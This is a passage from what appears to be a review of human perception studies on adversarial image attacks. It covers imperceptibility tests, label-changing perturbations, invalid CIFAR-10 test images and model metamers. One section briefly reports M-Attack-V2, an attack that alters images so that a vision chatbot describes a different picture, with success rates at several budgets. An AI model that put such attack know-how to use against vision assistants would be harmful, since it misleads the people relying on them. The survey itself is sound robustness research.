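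In all six experiments, the test of the null hypothesis that real images scored at least 0.2 higher than attacked ones gave a p-value of 1.000. We can safely conclude that people could see the attacks, because the opposite test, of "the gap is at most 0.2", then has a p-value of about 0.0005 or less. A failed equivalence test does not by itself prove that an attack is visible, just as a failed significance test does not prove that it is invisible.

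Participants rated real images lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments (0.59 and 0.72) than in the other four (0.92 to 1.03), although all the real photographs came from the same pool. They also took longer, at more than 8 seconds per image compared with 6 to 7. Fazlija and colleagues read this as a sign that subtler attacks made people doubt real photographs. If so, a rating of attacked images means little without the same participants' rating of real ones. For example, SemAdv's images scored slightly higher than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap between real and attacked images.

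The study's averages suggest a trade-off between fooling the model and escaping human notice, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated. NCF fooled the network most often and was the most visible, while AdvPP was lowest on both measures. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, tested separately on 50 more people, fits the pattern, with a success rate of 3.6% and a gap of 1.01. Ranking the seven attacks by success and by gap gives a Spearman correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven attacks at their default settings are weak evidence for a general rule, but they hardly support the conclusion that success and visibility are unrelated.

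### Did the robust target make the attacks more visible?

The target network may have influenced these results. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that had undergone adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They chose a robust network because small norm-limited noise already fools a conventionally trained one, but a robust network may force an attack to make larger changes. They noticed that the altered images looked cruder than the samples in the papers that introduced the colour attacks, either because those papers showed flattering samples or because the target was robust.

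To check whether the findings were specific to the robust target network, the researchers ran the altered images through four conventionally trained networks and counted how many each image fooled. Images that fooled more networks were not noticeably easier or harder for people to spot, with correlations between the count and people's ratings ranging from −0.16 to 0.08. This doesn't show how visible attacks against a conventional network would be, because every image was made to fool the robust one.

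The seventh attack gives slightly better evidence. It computes its changes on a set of other models and stops at the smallest budget that fools a second set, so it never tunes the changes to the robust network. People still noticed the changes, but they saw only the 108 images that also fooled the robust network, and these may contain larger changes than usual.

A direct test would be to attack the same photographs twice, once for each kind of network, and have people rate both versions. Participants cost about £215 per attack, so this is affordable. The ratings so far show that these attacks are easy to notice when they have to fool a robust network, and the gap could be smaller for a conventional one.

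### User studies inside attack papers

In papers that introduce a new attack, "imperceptible" may mean only that the change stays within a budget. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, add noise to personal photographs so that image generators cannot learn from them. In their problem statement, they equate imperceptible noise with noise within an ℓ∞ budget. But they also warn that some rival methods, whose noise they call visually imperceptible, may leave patterns that people can detect.

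Other papers include short user studies. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has two on M-Attack-V2, which alters an image so that a chatbot with vision describes a different image. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) includes a study of a patch that changes 14% of the picture and is meant to blend in. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes one on AIR, which relights a portrait and adds faint noise so that face-swapping software fails to copy the person's identity.

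The table gives d′, a measure of sensitivity that corrects for people's tendency to answer "altered", wherever it can be calculated from the published rates. For AIR, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as "altered".

| Study | Participants | Task | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first study, ε = 16 | Ten groups of users | Label 50 images, half of them attacked, as "perturbed" or "clean" | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
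| The same, ε = 8 | Ten groups of users | The same | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues, second study, ε = 16 | 10 people | Pick the 20 most perturbed of 40 images | 32% | No clean images | – |
| Dutta and Zhang | 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds | Say which image in a pair is adversarial, or that both or neither are | 4.2% | No clean pairs | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | 72 people | Rate visible artefacts from 1 to 5 | 34.5% | 7.4% | 1.05 |

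Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the attacked images at ε = 16 (that is, 16/255) passed the human check, even though participants knew to look for perturbations. So many passed because participants were reluctant to answer "perturbed". They wrongly flagged only 2% of clean images, so when they did flag an image they were nearly always right. These rates give a d′ of 1.85, which means that participants shown one attacked and one clean image, and forced to choose, would pick the attacked one about 90% of the time. The estimate is rough, because it comes from average rates and the false-alarm rate is so close to zero. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, d′ would be 2.1, and if it were 4%, d′ would be 1.55. At any of these values, people can see the attack fairly well.

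At ε = 8, the d′ of 0.88 corresponds to about 73% correct in a forced choice. The changes are much harder to see at this smaller budget, but people still detect them at above-chance rates. The attack also succeeds less often. In a comparison of budgets, it worked on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 68% of cases at ε = 16, 44% at ε = 8 and 13% at ε = 4.

The second study by Zhao and colleagues can only rank the four attacks by visibility, not measure how visible each one is. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed, when all of them were, ten from each attack. Since everyone had to choose 20 images, the share chosen had to average 50% across the four attacks. The shares were 84%, 54%, 30% and 32%, the last for M-Attack-V2. If the other three attacks had been harder to see, M-Attack-V2's share would have risen without any change to its images. Zhao and colleagues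 also conclude from the 30% and 32% that M-Attack-V2 is no more perceptible than its predecessor, but the study had only ten participants and no equivalence test, so it cannot establish that.

The same limit applies to Thurstone scaling, a standard way to turn many pairwise choices into positions on a scale. If people repeatedly say which of two attacked images looks more altered, the method can rank the attacks and estimate the distances between them. But the scale has no natural zero, so researchers can learn how far the best attack is from looking unaltered only if they include unaltered images in the comparisons.

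The IAP result looks the most impressive. Participants with technical training, most of whom knew about adversarial examples, saw the attacked and clean images side by side and picked out the attacked one only 4.2% of the time. They caught 94.5% of patches made by a version of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, so they had no general trouble with the task. But the 4.2% depends on the answer options, because participants with only a faint suspicion could say that both images looked clean instead of guessing. A forced choice between left and right would have shown whether they could do better than 50%.

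Without it, the informative comparison is between right and wrong picks. Each of the 28 people judged ten IAP pairs, so 4.2% is about 12 correct picks out of 280. A similar number of wrong picks would suggest that people were guessing, whereas no wrong picks would suggest that a few of them saw a difference. The mix of attacks may also have affected the result, since ten of the 20 pairs contained a conspicuous patch and participants who learned to look for that kind of noise may have missed subtler changes. Every pair included an attacked image, so the design cannot show how often people would have reported an attack when both images were clean.

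Lyu and colleagues did include original portraits. People gave AIR's images an artefact rating of 4 or 5 more than four times as often as they gave one to originals, and the d′ of 1.05 indicates moderate visibility, although they conclude that AIR has minimal impact on image quality. AIR still did clearly better than the two rival attacks in the study, for which the same calculation gives 1.73 and 2.09. Part of that advantage may come from AIR's tighter ℓ∞ limit on added noise, which was 0.02 against the rivals' 0.05. Artefact ratings may also miss the relighting altogether, because a relit face can differ plainly from the original without looking flawed. The ratings are useful to someone who wants to post a protected portrait that looks good, but they don't test whether people can see the alteration.

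The d′ values do not form a league table of attacks, because the studies used different images, tasks and participants.

### What a claim of invisibility has to report

Fazlija and colleagues ask researchers to publish the attack's success rate, the average ratings of real and attacked images, both equivalence results, and details of participants, exclusions, pay and time. The problems above suggest a somewhat longer list. Before calling an attack imperceptible, a paper should give:

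- the claim under test, including whether people saw the original beside the altered image
- the norm, budget and target model, the success rate at exactly those settings, and how the researchers chose the images
- the number of people recruited and kept, their relevant expertise, and the reason for each exclusion
- the full instructions and answer options, what participants believed about the share of attacked images, and the viewing conditions
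- the answers that the same people gave to unaltered images
- the answers to some obvious alteration, to show that participants would have reported a visible change
- a margin fixed before data collection, the reason for choosing it, and an equivalence test that allows for differences between people and between images
- the spread of results across images, so that readers can see whether a good average hides a few conspicuous failures.

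A claim that meets these conditions would be narrower than the usual one, because it would apply only to the perturbation budget, images and viewing method tested. It might read: "Sixty people who saw each image alone rated real photographs 0.05 points higher than attacked ones, with a 90% interval from −0.05 to 0.15, inside our margin of 0.2."

Researchers can work out in advance how many people such a result needs. Suppose the attack is truly invisible, and the gap between real and attacked images varies from one participant to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.2, the number of participants is

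n ≈ ((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.5 / 0.2)² ≈ 54

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failing each test, or 20% in all. If the attack instead leaves a small true gap of 0.1, that gap is only 0.1 points from the margin, and the required sample rises to about 155 people. Differences between images increase both sample sizes.

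## Testing whether a small change alters the label people give

An image can remain valid even after a plainly visible attack, because people may still give it the original label. Researchers have to ask people what they see to find out whether the label has changed.

### How to check an image

Several people who have not seen the original image label the attacked one, choosing from the model's categories or "none of these". The researcher sets an agreement threshold in advance, say 70%. If at least 70% give the original label, the image is valid. If at least 70% agree on another category, the label has changed, and if at least 70% choose "none of these", the attack has made the image unrecognisable. If no answer reaches 70%, people do not agree on what the image shows.

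A threshold means little without the number of raters, because small groups are more likely to reach it by chance. Suppose an image is so ambiguous that each person has a 50% chance of choosing the new category. With five raters, at least four must choose that category to reach 70%, which happens by chance for 19% of such images. With 20 raters, 6% of such images reach 70%, and with 40, fewer than 1% do.

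The answer options matter as much. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), workers saw attacked photographs and judged whether the network's answer was relevant. An answer counted as right if at least four of five workers agreed that it was, and about 22% of the answers passed. The attack did not necessarily change the label people would give in those cases, because a photograph can show several objects and the network may have switched to one that was already there. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) avoids this confusion by offering the original label, the model's prediction, "both" and "neither". But its seven participants judged 699 images, apparently with one person per image, so it could not apply an agreement threshold.

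Raters also make mistakes, and controls with known answers allow a correction. Suppose raters call 15% of attacked images changed. They say the same of 6% of unaltered images, and of 90% of images in which the researchers really did replace the object. The corrected share is then

(0.15 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) ≈ 11%

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many benchmark labels are wrong. The corrected estimate was inaccurate for ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. A human annotator found about 10% of the labels wrong, but the estimate based on two judges was 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, because the judges had caught only one of the 14 wrong labels. The correction is useful only when raters catch most real changes. The paper also reports a range by counting "unclear" answers first as correct and then as wrong, and a study of attacked images could do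 the same.

After some attacks, people still label most of the altered images correctly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs altered by a geometric-mask attack into ten categories, with no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply from the easy level onwards. Each level had only 25 images, but that is enough to show that most of the images stayed valid.

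Looking at the images can also expose mistakes in the attack. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, re-examined an attack by Jie Zhang and colleagues that had cut the accuracy of a defence Fort co-designed to almost zero. The nominal budget was 8/255, but the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation therefore grew by about 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255, which would overwhelm the image with noise. Zhang agreed. With the budget enforced, a stronger version of the defence kept just over 20% accuracy in a preliminary test.

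### Why no single budget works

Choosing a better value of ε cannot solve the validity problem, for reasons that Tramèr and colleagues set out formally. They represent the human labeller as a function O, which gives every image either a category or the answer "garbage" if people could not label it. A distance agrees with human labels if, for every image x, all images in the same category are closer to x than any image outside it:

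if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

If this fails for any choice of images, the distance is misaligned with human labels. The ℓ2 norm fails because it places a pineapple closer to the original goldfinch than a slightly brighter goldfinch. Their goldfinch became a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Raising every pixel value in a 224×224 colour photograph by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 × 388, or about 39, and everyone would still see a goldfinch.

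For an image x with label y, the smallest label-changing perturbation is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor "garbage" }

Suppose ε* is 19 for the goldfinch. A model that withstands every perturbation up to 15 may still be oversensitive and misclassify the brighter goldfinch at 39. If engineers raise the budget to 40 to include the brighter goldfinch, they also include the pineapple, and a model that meets this target has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, which is excessive invariance. Every budget between 15 and 40 produces at least one of these two failures. Because ε* also differs from image to image, a single budget for a whole benchmark will be too small for some images and too large for others.

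Changing the distance instead of the budget looks like the obvious remedy. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that agrees with human labels everywhere is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose someone has such a distance. They take one labelled example from each category, measure how far a new image is from each example, and choose the nearest. By definition, the example from the new image's own category is the nearest, so this procedure always gives the human label.
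- Suppose instead that someone has a classifier that always gives the human label. They define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier puts them in the same category and 1 otherwise. This distance satisfies the definition.

So anyone who could build a perfect distance could also build a perfect classifier. The result rules out a perfect distance but leaves plenty of room for a better one. The definition requires every picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog, which is far more than a benchmark needs. A distance that only ranked the brighter goldfinch ahead of the pineapple would make both failures rarer.

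### How easily a digit can change within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues then tested how often a change within the standard budgets can alter the label people give. They used MNIST because it was the only image set on which models had become robust to large perturbations. Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the idea of label-changing examples, had put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit, since otherwise any ordinary 8 that a network misclassifies as a 3 would count as an attack on a 3.

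Their program took 100 random test digits. For each one, it searched the training set for digits of other categories and picked one close to the original. It could also rotate, shift, shear or resize the training digits slightly during the search. It then moved the original towards the chosen digit as far as the ℓ∞ budget allowed. A second version was designed to change as few pixels as possible (a small ℓ0 norm). It undid clusters of pixel changes that were not needed to form the new digit, and its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Neither version used a model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

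Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of people chose the same new label.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated, few pixels (ℓ0) | – | 55% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

This is mainly because the budgets are large. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a budget of 0.4 can turn black into mid-grey, which is enough to draw a new stroke. Careless answers explain little of it, because everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

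The hand-made examples are the better guide to ε*, because a failed automated search doesn't prove that no small change would alter the label people give. At a limit of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, changes to the images could make people read at least a quarter of the digits as different ones. At 0.4, this rose to nearly nine in ten, with a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 94% for a sample of 50.

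The verdicts on individual digits are less reliable than one might expect from a study with 40 participants. The participants gave about 2,000 answers on some 400 altered digits, or around five per digit, so the 70% rule usually required four people out of five to agree. The published counts for the few-pixel attack also contain an error, because the 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus add up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. Neither problem could produce a figure like 88%.

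They then ran several models on the digits whose labels had changed. In the table, robust accuracy is measured against the original labels under an ordinary attack, and agreement is the share of relabeled digits to which the model gave the new human label.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
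| Binary-ABS, an earlier defence | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Network trained on PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The defended models score far higher than the undefended network against the original labels, but lower against the labels people give. The agreement figures at 0.3 come from only about 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is about seven correct answers. But in a larger comparison of networks trained on PGD with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the training budget rose. Training also did harm at larger changes than it protected against. Training at 0.3 gave almost no robustness at 0.4, while training at 0.2 was enough to make a network agree with people less than an undefended one did on digits changed at 0.3 or more.

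Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer, but this does not guarantee that the answer matches the label people give. One such model had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with them on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. People changed their labels on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that never changed its answer would score almost exactly the same.

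Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a rigid model's success on ordinary test digits to the uniformity of MNIST, where every digit is centred and straightened. The number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, although it would be a poor one for 8s in general. A change of 0.4 cannot push a black pixel above one half or a white one below it, so an attacker within the budget can barely alter the count. A network that relies on such features withstands the attack but also fails to respond to the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well brought networks' labels closer to people's, though networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

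Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off with another network. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9% but cut its agreement with people on hand-made examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then had ten people label 500 examples from the automated search, because the program's labels were unreliable. Further training on the program's labels reduced the undefended network's accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, whereas training on the human labels left it at 95.0%. When they trained a network on both PGD images and the human-labelled examples, it reached 79.0% accuracy under PGD and 71.0% agreement with people. The trade-off is therefore less severe than adversarial training alone suggests, at least on digits.

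### Photographs at the standard budget

A budget of 0.3 is about ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, so the digit results may not hold for photographs. The most direct evidence for photographs comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024 and asked why it was not higher.

They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted

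L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss under attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images, while A, B, E, α and β are constants. More weights and more images shrink the first two terms towards zero, so the loss approaches E. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit gave E = 0.48. A separate regression converts loss to accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, so the accuracy limit is about 90%.

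This limit is a long extrapolation. The best model took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰. A second formula they fitted gives E = 0.52, which converts to 87% in the same way. The floor in the loss could come from a weakness of this type of network or from images that no longer match their labels, and the fit does not identify the cause.

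Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of their research group labelled every attacked image, choosing one of the ten categories and stating high or low confidence. After each attacked image, they labelled its clean version. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right, the researchers put average human accuracy at 90.46%. This implies that the three raters were right on about 64% of the attacked images.

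They also sorted the 2,629 images, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set, and dropping them raises the model's score to 79.49%. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object of the original category.

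The close match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure could easily move by several points:

- The raters did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which puts their accuracy on clean images at 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. They would therefore have misread some 300 to 400 of these photographs without any attack. If so, the attack explains only about six of the 9.5 points that people lost.
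- Seeing the clean image straight after the attacked one may have helped the raters or anchored them to their first answer.
- Nobody checked the other 7,371 images. If people misread 3% of those, the estimate would fall to 88%.
- Raters had to choose one of the ten categories, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Three colleagues who knew the purpose of the study are also a narrow sample. The 90% does not measure people's robust accuracy, because the attacker targeted the network, not the people.

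The main finding still holds that some images within the standard CIFAR-10 budget no longer fit their labels. The rule for sorting images was lenient, since one confident correct answer outweighed any number of wrong ones, yet 727 images still failed it. The number of such images within the budget is uncertain, and no larger study appears to have repeated the count. The result may also depend on image size, because a 32×32 photograph gives people little detail to work with. For larger images, Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, but that is four times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

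In later work, Fort showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images that had been altered within 8/255 to fool a robust model, along with a short list of categories. Like the model, the audience overwhelmingly took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain. Fort doesn't report vote counts or answers for the unaltered pictures, so the demonstration shows that such images exist but little about how common they are.

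Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, looked for excessive invariance on a larger scale, using a diffusion model to make small edits meant to turn CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers into members of other categories. Robust models often kept the old label, and they were more likely to misclassify an unaltered training image if a small edit could turn it into something else. However, the study used a conventionally trained classifier to check that the edits had worked, and small, meaningless changes can fool such classifiers. The check is more credible because the diffusion model did not use that classifier's gradients, but people would have to label the edited images to confirm that the edits worked.

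### Why attacks on robust models change features people use

Noise computed on an ordinary network rarely looks like anything, but an attack on a robust network can make a horse look like a dog. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain this difference with a simple model in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that people use, and d weak features that people ignore. The strong feature equals y 90% of the time. Each weak feature is random, with mean αy and variance 1.

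An ordinary classifier can average the weak features, which cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.03, it is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2α, or 0.06, against the label reverses the sign of their means, and accuracy falls below 1%. People use the strong feature, which has not changed, so they see the same category. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature alone. It is right only 90% of the time, but an attacker can fool it only by changing that feature.

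The conclusion depends on the most robust feature also being the one people rely on. Tramèr and colleagues analyse a similar model with one more feature, which people ignore but which is even harder to alter than the one they rely on. In that model, a classifier can withstand nearly every attack within the budget and still disagree with people whenever the attacker changes the feature they rely on. Both accounts can be right, but for different data. The MNIST results fit the second, and the CIFAR-10 images that misled both raters and the model fit the first.

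An earlier experiment gives some support to the explanation by Addepalli and colleagues. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits on several networks and had online workers label the results, with one worker per digit. For undefended networks, people gave the attack's target label to 0.6% or 2.5% of the images, depending on the network design. The figure was 19% with adversarial training and 88% or 92% with the researchers' own defence, which trains the network so that attacked images resemble real members of the target category. However, each attack continued until the network was as confident in the wrong digit as it had been in the right one, which took perturbations about three times as large on networks with the new defence as on undefended ones. People may have switched labels partly because the images had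 changed more, so a fair test would compare networks at the same perturbation size.

Addepalli and colleagues adapted adversarial training to attacks that change how an image looks. At 16/255, some attacked CIFAR-10 images begin to look like another category, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the network to give the original label. When they doubled the budget of one standard method from 8/255 to 16/255, its accuracy on clean images fell by 16 percentage points. They therefore let the network move part of the way towards its prediction for a more strongly attacked image. This raised robust accuracy at 8/255 only slightly, from 49.9% to 50.9% on their smallest network. Their method uses the model's prediction in place of a human label, and they did not test that substitution on people.

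They also assumed that no change within 8/255 alters the label of a CIFAR-10 image, but the 727 invalid images contradict this. The two results may be compatible. Addepalli and colleagues' best network had a robust accuracy of 58%, compared with nearly 74% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. If attacks look more meaningful as the target becomes more robust, changes within 8/255 could leave labels intact in attacks on the weaker network but alter some in attacks on the stronger one.

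The safe budget also varies between images. Addepalli and colleagues observed that low-contrast images start to look like another category at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. For house numbers, many of which are faint, they halved the budget they treated as imperceptible, bringing it to 4/255. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes a similar case in attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 model. After an ℓ2 change of 1.12, a ship had acquired wheel-like shapes and could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse was still plainly a horse after a change of 1.2. Both observations rest on the researchers' own inspection of the images. Measuring ε* properly would require a psychometric curve for each image.

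## Finding images that models recognise and people do not

Tramèr and colleagues looked for excessive invariance in digits within a fixed limit on how much each image could change. In a more open search, researchers remove that limit, change an image a great deal while keeping the model's answer the same, and ask people what they see.

The idea goes back to the "fooling images" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* mutated images at random and kept whichever version a network assigned most confidently to a category. After 200 generations, a digit classifier labelled images that looked nothing like digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. Fooling an ImageNet classifier was harder, and mutating individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the thousand categories reached 99%. Mutating a formula that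 draws regular patterns raised the median to 88% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues described the images as unrecognisable to people, though participants in later work could sometimes pick the network's label from a list.

### Reversing the attack

A fooling image has no original, so nobody can say what its label ought to be. In 2022 Ali Borji proposed starting from a correctly classified photograph instead, and Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tried the test on people. The altered image has to meet two conditions:

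D(x, x′) > ε_l  and  f(x′) = y

Here x is the original image with label y, x′ is the altered image, f gives the model's answer, and D is a distance, in this case the ℓ2 norm of the change. The usual ε is a ceiling on the change, whereas ε_l is a floor. The program starts from the original and repeats the following step 60 times:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( clip( x′ₜ − α · gₜ ) )

The term gₜ is the gradient of the loss for the original label, rescaled and combined with earlier gradients. Subtracting it lowers the loss, so each step of size α makes the model more confident in its original answer. Clipping keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The projection Π does the opposite of the one in PGD and pushes the image away from the original whenever the two are too close. If ε_l is 16 and the image has moved a distance of 10, Π multiplies the change by 1.6.

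An ℓ2 change of 16 to a CIFAR-10 image averages about 74/255 per pixel value. This ℓ2 change is roughly nine times the largest that the standard budget of 8/255 allows.

The model can still be right about an image that meets both conditions, since slightly brightening the goldfinch was also a large change by this measure. The test therefore depends on asking people what they see.

### What five people saw

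Borji altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that a ResNet-18 would still classify them the same way, then showed them to five people, who gave 260 answers. They saw one image at a time, enlarged to 256×256 pixels, and chose one of the ten categories or "cannot tell", with no time limit. Some images contained random noise of the same size instead of the attack. The last two rows of the table show how a second network, VGG-11, did on the same kinds of image.

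| Minimum change (ℓ2) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answering "cannot tell", attacked images | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Number of answers, attacked images | 40 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 12 |
| People correct, noise | 85% | 73% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| VGG-11 correct, attacked images | 93% | – | 97% | 80% | 64% | – | 49% |
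| VGG-11 correct, noise | 93% | – | 54% | 20% | 15% | – | 15% |

The ResNet-18 was right on every image only because Borji excluded any image that it misclassified before or after the attack. Borji did not filter the images by people's answers, and their accuracy fell from 85% on the clean photographs to 8% at the largest change. This 77-point fall is therefore a better measure of the attack's effect than the 92-point gap between the model and people at the largest change.

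Five people are enough to show the gap exists. At the largest change, they answered correctly once, wrongly once and "cannot tell" ten times. If the 12 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the share correct would run from about 0% to 38%, far below 100%. A larger study is very unlikely to find that people recognise most of these images.

The pilot provides much less evidence about where recognition fails. Borji's intervals are 42% to 84% at a change of 5, and 16% to 58% at a change of 8, so the psychometric curve could be steep or gentle. Answers from the same person may be correlated, which would make these intervals too narrow, and five people are too few to show how much individuals differ.

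### Comparing the attack with noise of equal size

A change of 16, in any pattern, would damage a small photograph. To check whether the attack's pattern matters, Borji drew random Gaussian noise for each image, scaled it to the same ℓ2 norm as the attack's change, added it to the original and clipped the result.

People did better on attacked images than on noisy ones at five of the six sizes of change, but the differences were small. The largest potentially meaningful difference was at a change of 5, where people scored 63% on attacked images and 50% on noisy ones. With about 19 answers per condition, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −18 to +44 percentage points. Confirming a true difference of 13 points would take about 220 independent answers per condition. Borji therefore says that the pilot cannot separate the two conditions.

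The gap would remain even if people found attacked and noisy images equally hard to recognise, because the model would still keep its answer on images that people cannot read. The control only tests whether the attack leaves more or less for people to recognise than random noise does.

Borji used other models as stand-ins for people. VGG-11 classified attacked images much more accurately than noisy ones, and so did CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. At a change of 8, CLIP was right on 66% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 17% of noisy ones. Borji concludes that the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the structure of the attack, not from lost signal.

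The human answers give reason to doubt this. At a change of 8, people recognised 44% of the noisy images, while both stand-ins recognised only 15% to 17%. At a change of 16, people recognised 8% of the attacked images, while VGG-11 recognised 49%. The stand-ins are worse than people at recognising noisy images, and the attack partly transfers to VGG-11. Both weaknesses exaggerate the advantage of attacked images over noisy ones.

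On larger photographs the order reversed. Borji attacked a ResNet-152 on ten ImageNet categories, and at a minimum change of 100, CLIP recognised 33% of attacked images and 61% of noisy ones. This may be partly because random noise averages out over the many pixels of a large object. The noise control was probably also too weak, because clipping came after scaling. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, clipping would shrink noise of norm 100 to about 85. Nobody has shown these larger images to people, so it is still unclear whether the attack destroys more than noise does.

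### Matching the activity inside a network

Borji's attack fixes only the model's final answer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, also fixed what happens inside the network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer. To make one, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

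‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of activations for the photograph and A′ the list for the new image. In these networks each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so an image that matches at one layer also matches at every later layer, up to small errors.

Early layers keep most of the detail in a picture, so their metamers look much like the original. Later layers discard more, so their metamers can look very different. If a network discards only what people also ignore when they name an object, people should recognise its metamers at every layer.

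Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 adjustment steps for each image. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random image pairs matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category. About 20 online participants in each experiment saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

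For all ten conventionally trained networks in the main comparison, people recognised fewer of the metamers generated from deeper layers. Accuracy for the last layers was close to the 6% expected from guessing, whereas people recognised 89% of ordinary photographs in an earlier laboratory version of the task. People's answers for the late layers also showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently seeing some other object.

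These experiments use far more data than Borji's pilot. Because they start from noise, they show that unrecognisable matches exist and are easy to find, but not what share of all matches they make up. Every layer has at least one recognisable match, since the original photograph matches its own activations. When Feather and colleagues added a constraint that favoured smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than ordinary photographs.

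Another objection is that each person may have their own blind spots, which nobody can test for because nobody can compute a metamer for a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network greatly reduce its peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them. That shows the mismatch is avoidable in networks, but not how large the human equivalent is.

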